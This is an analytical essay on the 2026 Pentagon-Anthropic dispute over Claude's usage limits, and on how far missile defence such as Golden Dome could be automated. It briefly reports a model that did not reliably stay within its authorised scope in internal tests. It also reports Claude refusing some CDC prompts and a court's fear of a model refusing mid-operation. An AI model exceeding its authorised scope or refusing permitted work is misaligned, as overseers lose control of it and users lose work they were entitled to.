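Michael warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicts this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The usage policy is a contractual promise that the company has no technical means of enforcing. If Claude were part of the defence in the 90-second scenario, the interception would go ahead whether or not anybody called Anthropic, and the company could only complain afterwards that the Pentagon had broken its contract.

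A supplier could more plausibly withdraw slowly, by refusing to provide its next model or by putting pressure on the contractor that builds its model into military software. The Pentagon grew more afraid of this after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in an operation that involved Claude through the defence contractor Palantir. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir how the operation had used the model. Michael says Anthropic implied that it might withdraw the software if it disapproved. Anthropic denies expressing concern, and the court treats it as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use.

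Even if Michael is right about that conversation, a supplier that objects to a raid would cause damage over weeks or months. A missile-defence unit can prepare for that by keeping the installed version and testing a replacement from another company. It would need the same precautions against a supplier going bankrupt.

A model can also refuse a request without its maker intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during a missile attack could be as harmful as a wrong answer. Replacing the usage policy with "all lawful uses" would not prevent such refusals, because they come from the model's training or the filters around it, which amending a contract does not change. The Pentagon would have to find these refusals through testing, and it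 does test each Claude model before approving it.

### Whether the law already sets the limits

The Pentagon also argues that suppliers need not add limits because its forces must already obey the law. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons and wanted AI only for "all lawful purposes". Michael was more open about autonomous weapons, telling Pirate Wires that some of Golden Dome would have to be automatic because people in orbit could not find, target and shoot a missile in 90 seconds.

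The law settles very little in his two scenarios. Shooting down an incoming missile or an attacking drone is lawful, and the main danger is hitting something else by mistake. The Patriot crew that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003 acted within its rules. A commander could not work out from "all lawful uses" how often a model may be wrong before it is too unreliable to control a laser. American policy on autonomous weapons requires an appropriate level of human judgment, but the Pentagon writes that policy and can change it.

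### Whether Claude is too unreliable

Anthropic argues that current models make too many mistakes to control weapons by themselves. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also said it did not want to second-guess how the Pentagon ran operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the limits were unacceptable.

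Good evidence supports the general claim, including the run-to-run variation that Rabanser and colleagues measured. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

But the exemption for missile defence is hard to reconcile with this argument, because a model does not become more reliable when the weapon it controls is defensive. The exemption makes sense only if mistakes matter less in missile defence. The threshold for firing falls as the harm of letting a warhead through rises. If a nuclear warhead hitting a city is 10,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor on debris, a crew should fire at anything with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being a warhead. Even a system that identifies targets poorly could do that job if there were enough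 interceptors. Michael's claim that an automatic response in space carries little risk relies on the same reasoning.

If interceptors are few, mistaking decoys for warheads could use up the shots needed for the real ones. An interception within the 90 seconds would probably have to hit the missile while its engine was burning, when its destination is still uncertain and a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile. Destroying such a rocket soon after it left China would do far more harm than wasting an interceptor, and China might well treat it as an attack.

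The risk of a wrongful shot is easier to see at the sleeping base, because friendly aircraft use the same sky. At Tower 22, the crew was watching an American drone return when the hostile one arrived. A laser that fired at everything would have destroyed both. Stopping the attack would have been well worth the loss of a drone, but losing a helicopter and its crew would have been terrible. The base could reduce this risk by closing its airspace at night and letting the laser fire only inside a fixed boundary. That is a strong case for automatic defence, but it relies on a simple rule that doesn't need a language model.

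Anthropic knows how Claude tends to fail, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it has little direct knowledge of how Claude performs in military use. The Pentagon can see how Claude performs there but knows less about how it tends to fail. Anthropic therefore has good reason to share its test results and to refuse a sale that it thinks is dangerous, but little basis for ruling on individual operations, which it says it never tried to do.

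### What Claude would do in the last seconds

A language model would probably have no direct role in the final seconds of an interception. Michael gives two examples of what AI might do for Golden Dome: tell a warhead from a decoy, and choose a weapon to suit the missile's path. Those are tasks for a classifier and an optimiser, and the interceptor steers itself in those final seconds.

Large language models are also slow for missile defence. A missile at five times the speed of sound travels roughly 1.6 kilometres every second, so if Claude took five seconds to answer, the missile would have moved about eight kilometres. Drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour would move about 200 metres in that time, so a language model might keep up with a swarm.

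A single laser might not be able to stop a large swarm. Suppose it needs five seconds to destroy each drone and can start firing when the swarm is five kilometres away, which gives it two minutes. It could destroy 24 drones in that time. If 200 are coming, 176 would get through, whatever order the software chose for the targets. The base would need more lasers or another kind of weapon.

Claude could have far more influence before the attack than during it. Officers might use it to draft the rules for automatic fire or to turn a commander's priorities into settings for the optimiser. Engineers might use it to write part of the classifier's code. A mistake in any of this work could determine what the system shoots at months later, when there is no time to find the mistake.

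These earlier tasks are closer to what Michael was still complaining about in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview in which he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". His account is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding that the company had agreed to remove most of its restrictions. Michael may have been describing the older terms.

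### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
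| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect in November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

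In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. It also found that the government had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute targets covert sabotage, and Judge Lin did not consider a company's open insistence on contract terms a reason to suspect it of sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

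The appeals court's reasoning is more relevant to the missile scenario. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The majority relied instead on the company's influence over training and possible updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court found it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, even if its maker meant no harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

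The fear of refusal is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to exclude only one company, because any company's language model might refuse a request. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed from other companies in its position on the contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court attributed the ban to the company's refusal of a contract term and found no connection to its public advocacy. Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive from the same facts.

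On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December.

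The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". American forces had used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, so the designation did not reflect an urgent belief that the installed model was dangerous.

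### The terms other companies accepted

Michael says that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all accepted "all lawful use". In February, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the three had agreed to this for unclassified work and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. None of the companies responded to the newspaper's questions. The evidence about Google and xAI comes only from Pentagon officials, who had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated.

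OpenAI's stated terms look similar to Anthropic's. In a statement published on 8 July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions. Read literally, this would rule out using an OpenAI model to aim the laser defending the base while its personnel sleep. The quoted passage has no exception for missile defence, whereas Anthropic says it offered one.

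Those prohibitions seem to conflict with a contract that permits every lawful use. They may repeat what OpenAI thinks the law and Pentagon policy already require, in which case they would weaken if the policy changed. Or "direct" may have a narrow meaning, so that a model could rank the drones as long as other software fired the laser. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor that had just won work his company had lost.

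If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limit from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for keeping. The difference may be who interprets the limit when the Pentagon and the supplier disagree. The appeals court's ruling gives the Pentagon considerable leverage over OpenAI. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

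### Whether Congress should decide

The government holds that elected leaders and their officers control the armed forces, and that a technology company should have no veto. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. The argument is persuasive when a supplier wants a say during an attack, but much less so when it states its limits before signing, because the Pentagon can plan around them or buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought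 the obvious remedy was to cancel the contract.

An article in the legal publication Lawfare, quoted by Albergotti, argues that Congress should set the terms, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive through "bilateral haggling". A limit in one company's contract disappears when the Pentagon changes supplier, as the move away from Claude illustrates. Private terms are also hard for the public to check, which is why it remains unclear what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

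The Pentagon's argument that the law should be the only limit on how the armed forces use a model strengthens the case for legislation, because current law leaves much to Pentagon policy. Congress could not foresee every attack any better than Michael could, and a badly written statute would be harder to correct than a contract. But Congress could require the Pentagon to test a model under realistic conditions before letting it control a weapon, and it could define the kinds of defence in which a weapon may fire without a person's approval. Missiles with 90 seconds to impact would be easy to include. Drones that follow their attackers back to the truck would take longer to debate, and that debate should preferably happen before they are used.

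## How much of an interception Golden Dome would automate

Emil Michael built his 90-second missile scenario around Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which argues for building it urgently, says the order covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from both major and small powers. The order also calls for interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases its warhead and decoys. That leaves very little time, and whether a person could approve each shot depends largely on how many interceptors the Pentagon buys.

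### The plan and its state in late 2026

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, plans to build it in two stages, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect its existing radars and interceptors to protect against a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a shield that does everything the order requires. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader has indicated that the money is unlikely to arrive.

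The orbiting interceptors are still prototypes. Twelve companies entered a competition to develop them, with contracts and prizes worth up to $3.2 billion. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) describes four tests the interceptors must pass, from ground trials of components to operation in space as part of the whole shield. Around the start of December, the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control the interceptors after weak results in the first test, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and relayed in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* (2026). Guetlein had said in August that all the companies looked likely to continue, but he had not yet seen the results.

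Gopalaswamy and Dant wrote in October that the Pentagon had bought sensors and was buying interceptors but had "not yet bought the decision". They found no award for a rule connecting the two or for testing such a rule. The contest for control software suggests that they somewhat overstate the gap, although software can manage a fleet of satellites without settling who may order them to fire.

The orbiting interceptors, which leave less time for human judgment than any other part of Golden Dome, may never be built. Guetlein has said he would abandon them if they cost too much, and the Congressional Budget Office expects them to cost more than $700 billion.

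### From a person in the loop to full automation

Guetlein said at a missile-defence symposium in August that he wants operators to choose how much of the process runs by itself, "from none to fully automated". On 14 September he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move towards automation as the threat accelerated.

According to Defense Daily, Guetlein mainly wants AI to combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors. He also wants it to help choose a weapon for each threat, carry out the interception and assess the damage. The same software could do this work at any level of automation, which would change only whether the software has to wait for a person.

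### The seconds available while a missile's engine burns

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) provides the best public figures. It models two North Korean intercontinental missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. It excludes the larger and more sophisticated forces of Russia and China, which would be harder to stop.

| Seconds after launch | Liquid fuel | Solid fuel |
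|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
| The defence has a firing solution | 65 | 45 |
| Latest useful interception | 260–285 | 145–165 |
| Engine burns out | 289 | 170 |

A firing solution is an estimate of the missile's path that is accurate enough to aim an interceptor. An interception has to happen before burnout to be useful, because a missile that has nearly finished accelerating can already reach some American cities. The lower figures include protecting Alaska, while the higher ones leave out Alaska and much of the northern United States.

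The time left to decide is then

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{latest}} - t_{\text{solution}} - t_{\text{flight}}$$

For the solid-fuelled missile, the first two terms leave 100 to 120 seconds, so Michael's 90 seconds is realistic. But the interceptor needs most of that time to reach the missile. The study assumes that it accelerates at ten times gravitational acceleration to four kilometres per second. Its flight therefore takes about 20 seconds, plus a quarter of a second for each kilometre between the interception point and where its satellite would have been at that moment.

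An interceptor needs 120 seconds to cover 400 kilometres. Under the later deadlines, that leaves the defence 100 seconds to decide about the liquid-fuelled missile and none to decide about the solid-fuelled one. At 280 kilometres the flight takes 90 seconds, which leaves 130 seconds for the liquid-fuelled missile and 30 for the solid-fuelled one. These figures are approximate. The formula gives a maximum reach of 800 kilometres against the liquid-fuelled missile, whereas the American Physical Society puts it at about 1,000.

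A rival can shorten the time further. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates that a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle by burning for only 150 seconds. An interceptor 280 kilometres away would then have to be launched after no more than 15 seconds of decision time. Lamb, a physicist, also chaired the society's study, so his calculation is not an independent check on it.

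### What thirty seconds would cost

The defence cannot choose where its nearest interceptor will be when a missile takes off, because the satellites circle the Earth continuously. It can only put up enough of them that one is always close. Buying more interceptors is therefore a way of buying time to decide. The study gives these estimates for the number in orbit:

| Attack | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
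|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Waiting 30 seconds reduces each interceptor's reach by 120 kilometres, and the area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. Under the rough formula, the reach against a liquid-fuelled missile falls from 800 to 680 kilometres, so the defence needs nearly 40 per cent more interceptors. Against a solid-fuelled missile, the reach falls from 400 to 280 kilometres and the number needed doubles. The society's figures rise slightly more.

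All the figures are based on the assumption that every interceptor works and the enemy uses no countermeasures, and they exclude Alaska and northern cities. Even so, allowing half a minute for human judgment in a defence against ten solid-fuelled missiles would require another 20,000 interceptors.

This limits Guetlein's choice of settings. If the Pentagon buys only enough interceptors for a defence that fires immediately, operators can still insist on approving every shot, but some missiles will fly out of reach while they decide. Operators would have time to approve a shot only when an interceptor happened to be close to the missile.

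A decapitation strike would also be a problem for the peacetime setting, in which the system waits for a human decision. The strike would probably come while that setting was still in use, since it depends on surprise and the enemy would have good reason to avoid raising tensions beforehand. This matters less for the stage due in 2028, because existing interceptors engage later in the flight, when people have more time, but it would matter a great deal for interceptors in orbit.

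Thirty seconds would leave the officer little time for judgment anyway. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" to mean the time spent working out whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a trick, and whether the defence is working properly. The officer would have to absorb the answers and approve the shot in the same half-minute. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

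AI might recover some of that time. The society notes that machine learning and better sensors could speed up the estimate of a missile's path, though nobody has measured by how much. Detection and the firing solution are 15 to 20 seconds apart, so even an instant calculation couldn't save more than that unless the sensors also detected the launch sooner. Any saving would come from classifiers and tracking software, not from a language model.

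### More time later in the flight

Once the engine burns out, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The United States already has 44 ground-based interceptors for this phase. Suppose radars need five minutes to track the objects and an interceptor has to travel 3,000 kilometres, which takes about seven minutes at its top speed of 7.2 kilometres per second. If the warhead coasts for 20 minutes, the crew has about eight minutes to decide.

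Those minutes give a person time to approve the launch, call a superior and compare readings from several sensors. By then the defence can also see where the object will land, which removes some of the doubt about what is happening. But the warhead now travels with debris and possibly decoys. The American Physical Society reports that the defence would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not identify. At that rate, 44 interceptors would cover eight to eleven objects, and a single missile could carry more balloon decoys than that. More time would not help the officer pick out the warhead if no sensor could distinguish it from a balloon.

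Part of this defence is already automatic. The interceptor releases a small homing vehicle, whose computer compares what its infrared sensor detects with stored information about the warhead and chooses a target. The objects come into the sensor's view only about a minute before impact. No language model is involved. The system has destroyed its target in only 11 of 20 tests since 1999, most of them under favourable conditions.

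The final descent lasts only about 30 seconds, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026). Firing would have to be close to automatic, as it would at the start of the flight. The risk of misunderstanding is much smaller during the descent, though, because the object is falling on the United States and air resistance has already slowed the lightest decoys. Lack of time alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous automation would be. An automatic shot is most dangerous at the start of the flight, when the rocket is still over another country and its purpose is least certain.

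### The case for an automatic shot

A large attack would be harder to handle than the time budget for one missile suggests, because satellites might see hundreds of launches, each within reach of several interceptors. Gopalaswamy and Dant conclude that a person cannot decide on each shot in the seconds available. Each orbiting interceptor can be used only once, so sending two after the same missile may let another missile through. Software can compare those choices far faster than a crew can, and requiring crew members to approve hundreds of interceptor-missile pairings would make them responsible for decisions they could not really control.

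The intended target is also a machine. A correct interception kills nobody directly and may save a city, which makes it easier to justify than an automatic strike on people. But the society points out that an interceptor may stop the rocket without destroying the warhead, which could then fall and explode in China, Russia or Canada. That would be terrible, but the alternative is to let the warhead continue to an American city.

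Supporters also argue that missile defence makes a crisis safer. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) holds that it gives senior leaders time and options. If a single missile were flying towards Chicago and there were no defence, the president would have to think about retaliation before knowing whether the launch was deliberate. If the shield destroyed the missile, the president could spend days finding out. On this view, automating the decision to intercept gives the president more time for the much larger decision about war.

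I find no public test that would show whether a shield could do this reliably.

The argument also depends on the rocket being a real attack. If the shield destroys something harmless, American software will have started a new crisis for the president to manage.

### False launches and deception

Hundreds of rockets carry satellites into orbit every year, and no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States, so almost every launch the sensors detect in peacetime is harmless. Many governments announce their space launches, so a rule could exclude those, but an attacker could falsely announce a missile attack as a space launch.

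A mistake could involve a country that had no part in the launch. The American Physical Society points out that the defence would often have to hit a North Korean missile over China. The defence might fire dozens of interceptors, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. Chinese officers would have no more time to interpret the incoming interceptors than the Americans had to interpret the original rocket.

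An enemy could also deliberately trigger the system to fire. North Korea could launch cheap decoy rockets alongside a real missile, or program the missile to start in one direction and then turn. It could also launch a decoy first, wait for the nearest interceptors to leave, and send the real missile through the gap in coverage, which the satellites' own motion would take about 200 seconds to refill. Requiring a person's approval would not solve this, because hesitating over the first rocket is just as risky if that rocket is the real missile.

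The danger is greater if one automation setting governs the whole shield. Guetlein wants "no seams" between the Patriot, other ground-based systems and the Navy's ships. In space, an object on course for Washington is almost certainly hostile. Closer to the ground, Golden Dome would look for cruise missiles in a sky with thousands of airliners, where the Patriot crews' errors are more relevant. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that the command system may also spread to American forces overseas. Setting the automation separately for each layer would be much safer, so that permission to fire on its own in space never extends to aircraft.

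### How rivals might respond

Nuclear rivals deter each other partly because each expects to be able to strike back after an attack. Strategic stability, in this sense, means neither side gains by striking first. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its enemy could destroy 90 of them on the ground. If the enemy also has a shield that can stop ten missiles, the shield is almost useless against all 100, but it could stop the ten that survive a first strike. The country may respond by building more missiles or planning to launch them sooner.

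The Atlantic Council sees the same uncertainty as an advantage. An attacker who doubts that its missiles will get through has less reason to fire them, and the shield would help American forces survive to retaliate. Both arguments can be true, since China might be less tempted to launch a small attack in a dispute over Taiwan but also more afraid that the United States could attack first and escape retaliation.

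Rivals have some physical reason to worry about orbiting interceptors. Those placed to stop North Korean missiles would also threaten China's, and the United States could extend the system to cover Russia's. The interceptors could also attack satellites. The American Physical Society argues that a defence against nuclear missiles must be nearly perfect to offer decisive protection, but starts to affect an arms race immediately. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, similarly call orbiting interceptors expensive and brittle, and expect them to encourage destabilising responses.

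Attacking costs less than defending. The society estimated that adding one missile to an attack would cost about $20 million, and that matching it would cost the defence about 1,000 times as much. Launch prices have fallen steeply, which might cut the defence's cost by a factor of ten or more, but the defence would still have to spend far more than the attacker.

Automation adds a problem separate from the number of interceptors. If China knew that the system could fire without approval, a failed satellite launch or an ordinary missile test during a crisis would become more dangerous. China might helpfully warn the United States beforehand, but it might instead destroy some of the interceptors to protect its launches.

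### Rules written before the attack

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that Golden Dome must act at machine speed, but they want people to write and exercise the rules for the orbiting interceptors long before anyone needs them. They compare this with nuclear command, where governments have settled questions of authority through doctrine and law over 70 years.

Setting the rules for interception in advance is a better form of human control than a 30-second approval. Officers, lawyers and engineers could debate a rule for months, test it against thousands of simulated launches and correct it, which nobody can do while a missile is climbing.

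It would still be difficult to write a good rule for when the system may fire automatically. Requiring it to detect at least five launches first would protect almost every satellite launch, and it follows Stanislav Petrov's reasoning that a real first strike would involve more than a few missiles. But a rogue state might fire only one, and stopping such an attack is among Golden Dome's first priorities. The rule would therefore have to allow automatic fire at a single rocket, and a satellite launch also looks like a single rocket.

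Adding conditions to the rule helps only up to a point. It might require two independent sensors, a launch from a known missile base and no announced space launch. But a missile fired from a mobile launcher would not meet the second condition, and waiting for another sensor might use up the time left to intercept. A political leader should decide which mistakes are acceptable, because the choice is between risking an American city and risking a war with China.

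Their example of rules that worked is Israel's automatic public warning system, whose designers have had thousands of real launches to learn from. Golden Dome's designers have no real intercontinental attacks to study, so they would have to rehearse with simulated ones. They might build the same wrong assumption about an enemy into both the rule and the simulation, and the faulty rule would then pass the rehearsal.

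Dant may also have a commercial interest in the proposal. He is probably the Daniel Dant introduced as a vice president of KBR, a defence contractor, in AFA's *Target Indication from Space*, a panel transcript. His article praises a laser made by a KBR subsidiary and recommends giving integration contractors the work of connecting the system. This possible interest is a reason to question who should get the contract, but the case for written rules does not depend on it.

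### Who decides that the threat has grown

In his account, Guetlein does not say who would increase the automation. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. The crew on duty could decide quickly but might see only part of the crisis. The president has the authority and could see more, but might be the target of the attack. If the leaders cannot respond, someone must already have permission to act for them.

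Letting software change the setting would be worse. A program that classified the threat as growing would enable its own authority to fire, so one false reading could cause both the change and the shot. Suppose three interceptor satellites stop responding, perhaps because of an enemy attack or a debris strike. If their loss automatically raises the level of automation, the system becomes more ready to fire just when its own sensors have become less reliable.

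More automation can still be reasonable in a crisis, because a launch during a war is more likely to be an attack than one in peacetime. But a mistaken shot would also do more harm, because the other side is more likely to treat it as the start of a strike. Greater tension alone therefore does not show that firing automatically is now the better choice.

A sensible arrangement would have a named official raise the setting for particular regions and kinds of missile, and for a limited number of hours, after which it would fall back unless the official renewed it. The official could make this decision over minutes or hours, which is much more realistic than judging each missile in seconds. The United States would also have to decide how much to tell its rivals about the rule, weighing the risk that they exploit it against the risk that they set off the system by accident because they don't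 know it.

The same assessment of a growing threat might support an attack on missiles before they launch. Trump's order includes such "left-of-launch" measures, according to the Atlantic Council. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machist* warns that AI predictions of a launch could encourage pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces. Lack of time is a much weaker argument for automation here, because officials may have hours or days to question a prediction. A wrong prediction could also start the war that the shield is meant to prevent.

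### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for software that could inform these decisions, under the name Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck does not describe the project as part of Golden Dome, but it addresses the same problem of turning scattered sensor data into a picture that people or machines can act on.

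The software would issue "confidence-scored alerts" for workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows with a person on the loop and automated workflows. It would give people readable displays and send data directly to other machines in the command system. This matches Guetlein's plan, since the same alert could go to an officer or straight to the next program.

The five-second limit on showing a result would be fast for an intelligence analyst, but in the boost phase it takes up a sixth of a 30-second decision and shortens an interceptor's reach by about 20 kilometres. The preferred limit of two seconds would reduce that loss to eight kilometres.

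The confidence score matters more. A score of 90 per cent is useful if about nine in ten such alerts prove correct. The unit could check that against ordinary satellite launches and missile tests, but there are no real nuclear attacks to check it against. A program could therefore be well calibrated on routine launches and still be badly wrong about a nuclear attack. An officer can treat the score as one piece of evidence, but an automated workflow needs a threshold for acting on it, and whoever sets that threshold decides how often the system may act on a false alert.

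Companies must show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing tools, but that does not establish that the software is good enough to act alone. For example, a tool that misses 10 per cent of threats is a large improvement on one that misses 20 per cent, but it may still miss too many to be used without human control.

Another aim of the request is to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An analyst would struggle to check such a pattern, even if they had the final say. An article in The Space Review argues that military decision software should be able to show its reasoning, and presents Golden Dome as the pressing case. An explanation would help an analyst with an hour to spare or investigators after an accident, but an officer with 30 seconds could read perhaps three sentences of it.

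### Whether any of these projects uses a language model

Guetlein does not mention a language model in his public remarks about AI, and the armed forces already use other software for the tasks he describes. A company might well propose a language model to read the threat engine's intelligence reports, but the requirements Peck describes do not call for one.

The kind of AI involved in two partnerships between contractors is equally unclear. Northrop Grumman announced in July 2026 that it would work with the AI company Camgian on integrated air and missile defence, and BAE has teamed up with Scale AI on missile defence. Peck reports both without specifying the kind of AI. Scale AI could plausibly be supplying BAE with a language model, since it adapted one for the military in Defense Llama, or with labelled images for training classifiers, an area in which it has long experience.

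There is therefore no firm public evidence that Golden Dome or either partnership uses a language model, let alone that one would choose when to fire. If the Pentagon adds one, it would most likely use it for slower jobs, such as summarising intelligence before a launch or drafting the rules that the interceptors will follow. Mistakes in those jobs could matter as much as a wrong shot. For example, if a model's summary left out the announcement of a Chinese satellite launch, an official might raise the level of automation hours before the rocket took off, and the interceptors could then fire at it while following their rules correctly.

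## A language model assigning interceptors in simulation

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial language model, assign ten interceptors to ten incoming threats in simulation. The interceptors hit every threat, but the simulated raid was so easy that a model that merely repeated the starting assignment might have done just as well.

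### Assignment as a table of costs

For the base with twenty-four interceptors, weapon-target assignment included the chance that each shot missed. Autenrieb and Ostermann use a simpler form, in which sending interceptor i after threat k has a single cost c, based on such things as distance and speed. The aim is the lowest total:

$$\min \sum_i \sum_k c_{ik} z_{ik} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_k z_{ik} = 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

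Here z is 1 if interceptor i is assigned to threat k and 0 otherwise. The condition requires that each interceptor is assigned to exactly one threat. If there are enough interceptors, a second condition can require at least one for every threat.

Take an invented case with two of each:

| | Threat 1 | Threat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 2 | 3 |
| Interceptor B | 3 | 7 |

Choosing the lowest-cost pair first sends A to threat 1 at a cost of 2. That leaves B with threat 2 at a cost of 7, for a total of 9. The best way to cover both threats is to send A to threat 2 and B to threat 1, for a total of 6. This doesn't use A against its easiest target, but it avoids sending B to threat 2, for which B is badly placed.

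Without the rule that every threat must be covered, the lowest total is 5, reached by assigning both interceptors to threat 1 and none to threat 2. This is the worst defence unless threat 2 is a decoy.

The study's general formula omits the covering rule so that several interceptors can be assigned to one threat and decoys can be ignored. However, the cost formula, as printed, adds a threat's danger level to the cost that the solver minimises. Unless engineers score danger in reverse, a solver that is allowed to leave threats uncovered would tend to leave the most dangerous ones.

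### What conventional solvers guarantee

The study describes three conventional methods. The Hungarian method, from 1955, finds the pairing with the lowest possible total when there are as many interceptors as threats. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten threats in 3.6 million ways, but the method needs only about a thousand steps. Mixed-integer linear programming also finds a provably best answer. It can handle unequal numbers and strict limits such as range, but it slows down quickly as the problem grows. In an auction, interceptors bid for threats and pass their bids to their neighbours. This works with patchy communications, but the result is usually good but not provably the best.

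These guarantees apply only to the formula. If someone enters the wrong costs, the solver will find the best answer to the wrong problem.

Including hit probabilities makes the problem much harder. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) allows several shots at each target, which makes the formula nonlinear. It also treats weapon cost as a second objective, so there may be a range of reasonable trade-offs instead of one best answer. This version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

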